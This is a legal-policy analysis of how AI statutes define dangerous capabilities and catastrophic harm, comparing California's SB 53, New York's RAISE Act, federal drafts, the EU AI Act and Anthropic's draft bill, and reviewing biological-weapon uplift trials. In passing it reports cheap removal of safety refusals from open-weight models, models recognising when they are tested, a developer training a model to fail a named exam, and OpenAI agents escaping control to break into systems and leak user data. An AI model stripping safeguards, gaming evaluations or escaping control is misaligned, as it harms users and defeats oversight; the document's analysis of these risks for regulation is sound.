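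Gun law shows how a court might interpret "easily". Since 1968, the federal definition of a machine gun has included a weapon that someone can "readily" restore to automatic fire. In *United States v. Smith* (1973), a federal appeals court held that a gun needing about eight hours' work in a properly equipped machine shop met this test. A 2022 regulation on partly finished guns lists eight factors for deciding what "readily" means, including time, expertise, equipment and expense. The Supreme Court rejected a broad challenge to that regulation in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025).

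By these standards, removing the refusals from an open-weight model is easy. Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed them from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model in 2023, with one graphics processor and a budget under $200. Their version refused about 1% of harmful requests on the tests they used.

Removing refusals exposes only the abilities a model already has, but further training can add new ones, as in the $2,000 fine-tuning of DeepSeek's student model. A model with no listed capability on its release day could therefore gain one through a cheap training run, so the phrase may cover nearly every open-weight model except those too small to learn the skill. If Congress applied the phrase to the precursor list, anyone who had downloaded such a model might possess an illegal system, though the recklessness requirement would protect most of them.

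Developers can make the modification harder. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025). The models still lacked the knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens of such text. That is an improvement over refusals, but this training took only 1.2 × 10^19 operations by the 6ND formula, or about $17 of chip time. Collecting the text would be much harder than paying for the chips. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information when someone included it in the prompt.

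A better statute would specify who might modify the model and how much they could spend. A tester could then spend that amount trying to bring out the capability. OpenAI did something similar before it released its gpt-oss open models in August 2025, fine-tuning the larger one to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below its "High" risk level in both areas. Under a law with a fixed budget, a developer could cite that kind of result in its defence.

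### Testing comes after training

A developer can measure a capability only once it has a model to test. By then, the training that a ban was supposed to prevent has happened, and someone could steal the weights. Testing partway through training helps, but the first version to fail the test already has the capability.

Developers can predict some test results. For its 2023 GPT-4 report, OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute to forecast GPT-4's pass rate on a set of coding problems, and the forecast was close. OpenAI warned in the same report that other abilities remained hard to predict. Nobody has shown that such forecasts are reliable for a model's ability to help with weapons or to deceive, and a developer who could face prison would have an incentive to forecast a low score.

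Capabilities can also appear after release, when users find better prompts or connect the model to new tools. Test scores may understate ability, partly because some models recognise when they are being tested.

So a ban on training needs a trigger that a developer can check in advance, and in practice that trigger has been the amount of compute. Under Biden's order, the operation count came before the test results. Sanders and Casar combine their precursor ban with a pause that starts at 10^25 operations. The pause can stop a training run before it begins, but a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations could still turn out to have a precursor trait.

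The bill's ban on possession makes this worse. A company that tests its model and finds a forbidden trait has learned that it possesses an illegal system, and the test result is evidence against the company. Its lawyers may therefore advise it to test less. Federal rules on dangerous pathogens deal with a similar problem. A hospital laboratory that finds anthrax in a patient's sample does not need the usual registration if it secures and reports the sample, then destroys or transfers it within seven days. An AI law could give developers a similar grace period.

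### What arms control treaties measure

Arms control treaties mostly don't work by banning specified amounts of ingredients. People who want a ban on dangerous AI often argue that they do, and that an AI treaty could therefore ban specified capabilities.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most countries to make or acquire nuclear weapons, but it sets no limit on plutonium. Japan legally owns about 44 tonnes. For planning, the International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that about 8 kilograms could be enough to make a bomb, and Japan has more than 5,000 times that amount. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 likewise bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose, and it also lists chemicals and quantities that countries must declare. For example, a country must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of phosgene a year, although using phosgene to make plastics is legal.

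Both treaties ban the weapon and use a measured quantity to trigger inspections. The closest equivalent in AI is a compute threshold that triggers testing. But 8 kilograms of plutonium is about as useful to a bomb maker today as it was decades ago, while the compute needed for a given AI capability falls about sixfold a year.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a better precedent for a capability trigger, because it banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It defined a ballistic missile's range as the greatest distance reached in testing, and a cruise missile's as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel, even if it had never flown that far. An AI law has to make the same choice between a model's best test result and its underlying ability. Even with these clear definitions, the United States accused Russia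 of testing a cruise missile beyond the limit, while Russia put the missile's range at 480 kilometres. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

### The assault weapons ban

The American assault weapons ban of 1994 shows how a precise list can fail. It named certain guns and also covered any semi-automatic rifle that took a detachable magazine and had at least two of five features, such as a folding stock, a bayonet mount or a flash suppressor. Several manufacturers made the same rifles legal by leaving off the bayonet mount and the flash suppressor. The criminologist Christopher Koper's evaluation for the Justice Department in 2004, the year the ban expired, found that the features had little to do with how the guns worked. Koper thought the law's separate limit of ten rounds per magazine mattered more, since it affected how many shots someone could fire without reloading, but larger magazines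 made before the ban remained legal.

Weapons uplift and hacking contribute directly to harm, so they are closer to magazine size than to bayonet mounts in a gun law. But a developer might change a model's test result without making the model less dangerous. If a statute named a particular virology exam, a company could train its model to fail that exam, much as a gunmaker leaves off a bayonet mount. If the company instead removed the knowledge from the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, the model would be safer as well as legal. A regulator could distinguish these cases by changing the questions and retraining the model before the test, so the statute should name the capability and let the regulator choose the exam.

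## How a law describes catastrophic harm

A law's harm clause often names the same dangers as a capability list, but it must also specify how much damage counts as catastrophic and how the model must be linked to that damage. California's SB 53 is the best text to start with because later American drafters borrowed much of its wording.

### The elements of California's clause

SB 53 calls the harm "catastrophic risk". Its definition, in the text that AGORA reproduces, has five elements:

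| Element | SB 53 | Example that falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | A "foreseeable and material" risk | A danger that no reasonable developer could have anticipated |
| Causal link | The developer's work on the model "will materially contribute" to the harm | A bomb maker who used the model only to fix his spelling |
| Size | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | An explosion that kills 40 people and injures nobody else |
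| Route | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading its developer's or user's control | A person who plans a conventional bombing with a model's help |
| Exclusions | Information that is publicly accessible in a similar form; lawful federal activity; harm involving other software, if the model did not materially contribute | A lawful operation by the US military |

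Serious injuries count the same as deaths, so 30 deaths and 21 serious injuries would meet the casualty threshold. But casualties and property damage are counted separately, so an attack that killed 45 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither threshold. "Property" includes intangible property, so ruined data could count towards the $1 billion threshold, but hospital bills and lost wages probably would not. The Legislature doesn't explain the two thresholds in its findings, though they are roughly consistent with each other. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13.7 million, which puts 51 deaths at about $700 million.

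The cyberattack route applies only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a gang directed a model step by step through an attack on a hospital's computers, the clause probably wouldn't apply, even if more than 50 patients died. The exclusion for public information covers only information available from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer can't excuse its own model by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

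LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes how 700 OpenAI agents broke into secure systems at Hugging Face. OpenAI later admitted that its agents had also leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and entered a nonpublic Australian government Medicare portal. The agents had escaped control and carried out cyberattacks, which are two of California's routes to catastrophic harm, but the known damage was far below the state's $1 billion threshold. SB 53 requires developers to report loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The June 2026 federal draft would require a report on any loss of control of a frontier model, even if no one was hurt.

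SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk mainly determines what large developers must assess and publish, and which false statements they can be penalized for. The law doesn't prohibit models that pose such a risk, so if the definition is a little too broad, a company may have to write a few more pages. The definition would need more careful wording in a law that lets the government stop a release.

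### New York and the federal draft

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The National Law Review reports that this meant at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, "caused or materially enabled" by the developer's model. The harm could come about through weapons or through almost any serious crime that a model might commit on its own. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, which is a hard test to meet for a rare disaster.

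Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, says this version is closer to California's law. The New York State Senate text now refers to more than 50 people, a single incident, and a model that will "materially contribute" to the harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, as California's does.

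The U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft of 2 June 2026 keeps California's 50-person and $1 billion figures and its routes to harm, but drops the single-incident limit. The harm must come "as a result of" what the model does, while California requires only a material contribution. Help with a weapon counts if it "is not publicly available", even if it is not expert-level, so one minor unpublished detail might be enough. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that followed in July, uses the same two figures.

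### How much one word can change

Courts have already interpreted most of these words in other areas of law. In *Bonnington Castings v. Wardlaw* (1956), a Scottish foundry worker developed lung disease from two sources of dust, only one of which was his employer's fault. He couldn't prove that he would have stayed healthy without the dust his employer was at fault for, but the House of Lords ruled for him because that dust had materially contributed to the disease.

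The federal draft's phrase "as a result of" may be stricter than California's wording. A federal drug law imposes at least 20 years in prison if a death "results from" the drug a dealer sold. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the buyer had taken several drugs, and experts couldn't say that he would have lived without the dealer's heroin. The Supreme Court held that contributing to the death was not enough. A judge might be less strict with a reporting law than with a prison sentence. But if a model only sped up work on a weapon that terrorists would probably have built anyway, California's wording covers the model more clearly than the federal draft's.

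The word "material" can cover a disaster even if it is unlikely. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about what companies must tell investors, the Supreme Court said that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. Under that test, a small chance of a thousand deaths could easily be material.

The single-incident limit could lead to long arguments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the World Trade Center's leaseholder and its insurers disagreed over whether two planes hitting two towers counted as one "occurrence" or two, with billions of dollars at stake. Juries found one occurrence for some insurers and two for others, depending on the policy's wording. Suppose unsupervised AI agents commit 10,000 thefts of $200,000 each, or $2 billion in total. In California, the developer would argue that these were 10,000 small incidents, and the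 state would argue that they were one campaign. The federal draft avoids this dispute, but it sets no period over which to add up the harm, so a popular model's total could grow for years.

The word "imminent" matters most in laws that let the government stop a model. According to the *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines this as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A risk can be present even if the harm is years away, so "imminent" excludes very little under this definition. The Supreme Court read a hazardous waste law similarly in *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), holding that the threat must exist now but its effects may come later. Without such a definition, a company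 would argue that "imminent" means the harm itself is about to happen.

### Europe's broader definition

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that depend on the model. The Act sets no minimum number of victims or amount of damage, so widespread discrimination could qualify even if it caused no deaths.

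The phrase "society as a whole" is little help to a developer planning its tests. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is more specific. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, meaning the large-scale use of AI to distort people's beliefs or behaviour. They must also look for other systemic risks. The code doesn't bind companies or courts, but the European Commission has said it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow it, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

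This arrangement deals with new dangers better than California's does. Companies have a short list to work from, and the Commission can still act on a danger that isn't on it. The drawback is uncertainty over how much harm is "significant".

### The bill Anthropic circulated

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that governments be able to block models posing a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress, which set a much stricter test for blocking a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk also had to involve more than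 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for the order. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, writes that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

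The draft would also stop other federal agencies, state legislatures and state courts from suspending a model on these grounds. A strict test does less damage when other officials can act under other laws, but under this draft a dangerous model that did not meet the test might have stayed on the market until Congress acted. Hashim does consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

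陈 (2026) points out in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* that no publicly disclosed AI incident would have met the draft's threshold. This only partly counts against the draft, because the threshold applies to what a model might do next, and a minor incident can be evidence of a much larger danger. The department would still have to persuade a judge that the larger harm was imminent.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said that the company had taken the risk threshold from California law, and that it was probably time to reconsider that threshold. He argued that courts should apply a meaningful standard because the government could abuse a power to halt models, but that the standard couldn't be so high that nobody ever used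 the power. He compared the court procedure to urgent action on workplace safety and chemical risks.

The figures do come from California, where they determine what a company has to assess and report, but Anthropic's draft used them to decide when the government could intervene in an emergency. The workplace comparison also supports the critics. Under the federal workplace safety law, a court can act to protect a single worker, and a danger is imminent if it could cause death or serious harm before ordinary enforcement could remove it. An AI law could use that definition to cover any danger that can't wait for the usual procedure. Mowshowitz would go further. Because some mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, he wants the government to block a model first and argue about it in court afterwards. He accepts that officials could abuse this power, and describes the government's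 earlier action against Anthropic's Fable 5 as ad hoc and damaging.

Cimino promised to revise the draft's wording on preemption, which determines the state laws it would override, and offered to discuss blocking further. On 7 December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He also conceded that the preemption clause was too broad and said federal rules should mainly be a minimum that states can exceed, according to 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI"踩刹车"？* (2026).

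### Ten expected deaths and forty

Two invented models show how these tests differ. Model A has an estimated 1% chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 1,000 people. Model B is almost certain to contribute, within the next year, to one attack that kills 40 people and seriously injures nobody else. Suppose that both attacks involve a biological weapon, which is a route in every American text here, and that both models took more than 10^26 operations to train. The expected number of deaths in the first year is the probability multiplied by the number killed:

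Model A: 0.01 × 1,000 = 10

Model B: about 1 × 40 = about 40

| Text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as amended (enacted) | Covered, if a 1% risk is "material" | Not covered |
| Federal discussion draft, 2 June 2026 | Covered, on the same condition | Not covered, unless later attacks take the total above 50 |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency suspension (introduced bill, July 2026) | Covered, if the risk is "present" | Not covered |
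| Anthropic's draft, blocking a model (October 2026) | Probably not covered, because the attack isn't imminent | Not covered |
| EU AI Act (enacted) | Probably covered | Possibly covered |

The American texts that cover only Model A leave out the model with four times as many expected deaths. A reasonable defence is that criminal law and product liability already deal with disasters that kill 40 people, and a large company could pay for the damage, about $550 million at the Transportation Department's value per death. The company might not survive a bill for 1,000 deaths, at nearly $14 billion. Model A's risk also builds up over time, and the chance of at least one attack in ten years is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. Model B is also unusual, since most attacks that kill 40 people would seriously injure at least 11 more.

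That defence works for a reporting duty but not for an emergency power. If officials know that a model will almost certainly help kill 40 people this year, they should be able to stop its release, but none of these American emergency powers would let them. A drafter could fix this by lowering the number of victims required when the harm is very likely.

Under the June draft, auditors would assess whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its "level of catastrophic risk", taking into account the probability and size of each. This test counts benefits of any size, but counts harms only if they are very large. If Model A's contribution to medicine were likely to save 11 lives a year, a simple count would favour it. Model B's 40 deaths would not enter the calculation, because they fall below the catastrophic threshold.

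### Where harm clauses work and where they fail

A judge can apply a harm clause without a theory of intelligence. They can decide whether a model might help someone release a pathogen even if they can't say whether it matches human cognition. Developers also know from the clause what to test for, and courts have some basis for deciding whether a safety framework is adequate. Developers of harmless systems have little work to do. For example, the developer of a superhuman chess program could explain in a paragraph why it won't kill 50 people.

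The main weakness is that the list of routes to catastrophic harm can be incomplete. California's list doesn't mention the seizure of power. Anthropic's June framework named AI that speeds up AI development as a danger, but its October draft left this out of the grounds for blocking a model. Harms that occur one at a time can also be missed. If a chatbot contributed to 500 suicides a year, each would be a separate incident, and none of California's routes would obviously apply.

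The risk is also difficult to prove before a disaster. The chance of no attack in the first five years is 95% if the 1% annual estimate for Model A is right, and 99.5% if the true risk is only 0.1% a year. Officials could therefore learn very little about which estimate was correct from five years without an attack. They would have to rely on tests and expert judgement, which a developer could dispute. This is tolerable under a reporting law, because the developer has to make its own assessment and publish a summary. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have had to win that dispute in court before anyone was hurt.

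### Who owes the duty

A harm clause can describe a danger without identifying who must prevent it. Several companies might contribute to an attack involving Model A, including the one that trained it, the one that fine-tuned it and the one that rented out the chips. SB 53 assigns the duty by using the terms "frontier developer" and "frontier model" in its definition of catastrophic risk. If Model A had taken only 5 × 10^25 operations to train, it would fall below the law's compute threshold and so pose no catastrophic risk under California law. The New York and Illinois laws also rely on a compute threshold.

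Anthropic's June framework would cover that smaller version if its developer were large enough. Quartz (2026) reports that the framework applies above 10^25 operations if the developer also has more than $500 million in AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion on AI research. Without any such thresholds, the duty would apply even to a student fine-tuning a small model.

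## Rules on help with biological weapons

Help with a biological weapon is better suited to a specific rule than the other harms these laws name. Making the weapon is already a crime, and nobody disputes that a deliberate epidemic would be a disaster. Researchers can also measure how much a model helps by giving it to one group and withholding it from another. A legislature still has to decide how much help is too much and what baseline to measure it against.

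### What the law already forbids

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids countries from developing, producing or keeping biological agents of types or in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It uses purpose as the test because a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory may hold the same organism. The treaty binds governments, and each must forbid the same conduct on its own territory.

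The United States restricts help with biological weapons mainly through 18 U.S.C. 175, which carries a sentence of up to life in prison. The statute makes it a crime to knowingly develop, acquire or possess a biological agent "for use as a weapon", or to knowingly assist a foreign state or an organisation in doing so. Someone who helps a lone attacker can be guilty of aiding and abetting. Another statute, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), forbids teaching people to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the lesson to be used for a violent federal crime, or knows that the pupil intends to use it for one.

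The select agent rules depend much less on motive. They rest on two further statutes, 42 U.S.C. 262a and 7 U.S.C. 8401. They list dozens of organisms and toxins that a laboratory may hold only if it registers and the government vets its staff. A researcher who keeps a listed virus in an unregistered laboratory is breaking the law even if they mean well. But the rules cover materials, and a chatbot supplies only information.

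That doesn't cover a developer who means no harm. Suppose someone makes a pathogen with a general-purpose chatbot's help. The user has violated section 175, but the developer knew nothing. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that aiding and abetting requires intent to further the crime, with advance knowledge of it. *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) is closer to the chatbot example. The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack sued three social media companies for aiding it. The Court ruled unanimously that the companies weren't liable merely for offering a service to everyone while knowing that some terrorists used it.

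A developer's legal position changes once it learns what a particular user is planning. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, writes that the company blocked them voluntarily and that there are no legal guardrails, which is a little too strong. If a developer knows that a user intends an attack and lets its model go on teaching them, section 842(p) might apply. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also requires a large developer to comply with the safety framework it publishes, so Anthropic may have had a duty to act if its framework promised to. But SB 53 lets the company choose its safeguards, and weaken them if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

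### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Anyone who wants a physical copy of a digital genetic sequence needs DNA, which companies make to order. Under a screening rule, the company checks who the customer is and whether the order matches a sequence of concern. The rule applies whatever software the customer used, so it doesn't need a definition of AI.

American nucleic acid screening began as voluntary guidance in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The Biden administration made screening a condition of federal funding for life sciences research in 2024. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) asked whether they had done so.

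The replacement came on 5 November 2026. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines from approved suppliers, which must verify customers and screen orders. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed it but pointed out that it covers only people who receive federal funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins added that it leaves out machines already in use, and that DNA synthesis isn't the only way to make a pathogen more dangerous. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has to run the system without adequate new funding.

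The rule therefore still doesn't cover a private company or a person working alone. The gap is smaller in practice because many of the largest suppliers already screen all their orders, according to GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*. But a person with bad intentions can look for a supplier that doesn't.

On 29 January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to close the gap, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would require the Commerce Department to write regulations on gene synthesis screening. According to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, these would cover every supplier selling to American customers, with audits and adversarial tests. Foreign suppliers would have to comply to keep those customers, and Hopkins (2026),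 in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks this could spread screening abroad without a treaty. The bill is still pending and, like the federal AI bills, will lapse if it isn't passed before the current Congress ends.

Congress should require DNA suppliers to screen orders, whatever it decides about AI. Screening is a second barrier if a model's safeguards fail, and it still applies when someone uses a model that no AI law covers. It cannot replace a rule for developers, because a model can help with parts of a plot that don't involve ordering DNA.

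### Three baselines for help

AI laws and proposals have described the forbidden help in three main ways. SB 53 refers to "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a weapon. The June 2026 discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives covers "assistance that is not publicly available". Under President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, the test was whether a model was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts".

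These phrases compare the model with different things: an expert, the public library, and what an amateur could do before. The table applies them to four invented models, all of which meet the law's other conditions, including those on model size and the scale of the harm.

| What the model does | SB 53 (enacted) | June 2026 draft | Biden's order (revoked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patiently tutors an amateur using ordinary textbook material | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered, if the amateur does substantially better |
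| Supplies one small unpublished detail that any technician would know | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Solves an unpublished problem for a professional virologist | Covered | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Gives an amateur expert help that a rival's free chatbot also gives | Covered | Arguably not covered | Covered |

The last row differs because only California's law rules out another chatbot as a public source. Under the federal draft, a developer could argue that once a free chatbot has revealed some dangerous knowledge, that knowledge is publicly available and every later model may repeat it. The sponsors could fix this by copying California's wording.

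California's own baseline, expert-level assistance, is excluding fewer models. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found that they outscored every human expert on its knowledge tests. Anthropic reports that Claude comfortably outperforms virologists at troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. If an expert-level answer is enough, most frontier models now meet the baseline whenever they don't refuse. But a model could meet it while barely helping an amateur, who may not be able to tell whether they have followed the answer correctly.

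The tutor in the first row is the opposite case. It contains no secrets and gives no expert advice, but it might help thousands of people get past the point where they would have given up. If the law is meant to keep the number of capable attackers small, Biden's wording fits best, though it leaves out help to people who are already skilled. An early version of California's SB 1047 avoided that problem. Its test was whether the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model, whoever the user was. Both tests require evidence about what people can do with and without the model.

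### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial provides that evidence. The organisers recruit people who resemble the users they are worried about, such as students with no laboratory experience, and randomly assign them to two groups. Both groups can use the internet, but only one can use the model, often with its safeguards switched off. Everyone attempts the same task, and graders who don't know which group each person was in score the results.

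Volunteers do harmless substitute tasks, since asking them to make a weapon would be unethical. The trial produces an effect size, such as a difference in success rates, and a confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data and is wide when the trial is small.

Suppose that 5% of the internet-only group succeed, and 10% of the group with the model. The developer's critics can say that the model doubled the success rate. The developer can say that it added five percentage points, or that 90% of people still failed. All of these statements are correct, but a statute that says only "significantly increases" doesn't settle which one counts. The first and last rows of this table show how far the two measures can diverge:

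| Success without the model | With the model | Ratio | Difference | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 2 | 0.1 points | 1 |
| 5% | 10% | 2 | 5 points | 50 |
| 50% | 55% | 1.1 | 5 points | 50 |

A law triggered by a doubling of the success rate would cover the first two models, while one triggered by a rise of five percentage points would cover the last two. The difference in rates is closer to what a legislature cares about, because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the number of extra attacks. But a 5% success rate in a classroom exercise does not mean that 5% of real plots would succeed, and ratios often carry over better than differences between groups with different starting rates. An agency could therefore take the ratio from a trial, apply it to its own estimate of how often real attempts succeed, and compare the resulting difference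 with a limit in the statute.

It would also need a large trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10% at the usual significance level, the organisers would need about 430 people in each group. With 77 in each, they would likely see about four successes without the model and eight with it, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in the model's favour almost one time in five.

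### What the trials have found

Early trials found that AI models gave people little help in planning biological attacks. In 2024 OpenAI had 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answer questions about the steps of creating a biological threat, some of them with access to GPT-4. Access raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes this as at most a mild uplift that was not statistically significant. The same year, the research organisation RAND had small teams plan attacks on paper, and found no significant difference in viability between plans made with and without AI. Both trials tested models that are now far less capable than the best available.

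Anthropic's trial in 2025 had a different result. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). People with only the internet averaged 25%, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release that model under stricter safeguards. However, the trial measured the quality of written plans, and a plan that scores 63% may still contain an error that makes it useless.

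*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. It reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices weren't using them well. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

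A newsletter critique, *Novice Uplift?*, points out that accuracy rose from 5% to 17%, so the novices still got most answers wrong. That is a 3.4-fold increase, and rounding can't explain the difference from the headline figure, which is presumably an odds ratio or an estimate from a statistical model. A statute that set a limit of "four times" would have to specify how to calculate the increase.

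The best evidence about physical work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 153 people with minimal experience had eight weeks in a real laboratory to complete tasks relevant to producing a virus, using harmless materials. The researchers registered the design in advance, and the assessors didn't know who had used AI. On the main measure, finishing all three core tasks, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

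The trial does not rule out a large effect in either direction. The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. The organisers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. They calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

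Other results from the trial favour AI somewhat. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group. A model that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers ran this analysis after seeing the main result, so it deserves less weight, but it suggests that any average benefit from mid-2025 models was modest. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

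One explanation was that laboratory work depends on manual and visual skills that a chatbot can't teach. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives another, based on the participants' conversations and notebooks. One task included a planning stage that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials, of whom 12 finished the task. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable plan. The success rate for the hands-on part may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56), and bad advice from the models contributed to the failures. The 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

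Trials with experts are rarer. Anthropic tested a few dozen biologists with doctorates for its 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview. Those with the model averaged 64% of the available score on a written virology exercise, against 37% for those with only the internet. The graders considered none of the plans fully viable. The ratio between the two scores is smaller than in the 2025 trial, but a legislature might worry more about this result because experts have less left to learn.

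| Trial | Participants | Kind of task | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8–10 | Written plan | 25% of marks | 63% of marks | 2.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Computer problems | 5% correct | 17% correct | 4.16 as reported (2.63–6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory work | 6.6% finished | 5.2% finished | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
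| Anthropic, 2026 | A few dozen experts | Written exercise | 37% of score | 64% of score | 1.7 |

AI clearly helps with the parts of biology that people do at a desk. It is much less clear how much it helps in the laboratory, and the one large trial used models that are now more than a year old. Anthropic already treats several of its newer models as able to give significant help with known weapons to people with a basic technical background. A law can reasonably treat current frontier models the same way until better evidence arrives.

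### Writing a trial into law

When a trial is small, the burden of proof can matter more than the limit a rule sets. With the Hong trial as evidence, the government would lose if it had to prove that a model doubles a novice's chances, because the success rate didn't rise. But if the developer had to prove that its model doesn't double them, the developer would lose, because the interval for the effect extends past 2.

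Laboratory trials are also too slow to run before every release. METR (2026) reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work, during which companies released four new frontier models. A company usually has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR therefore proposes a large trial about twice a year, with quicker tests for each model in between. If a trial then reveals a problem, the company can tighten its safeguards. It can't do this for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released, so a statute should require stronger evidence before release.

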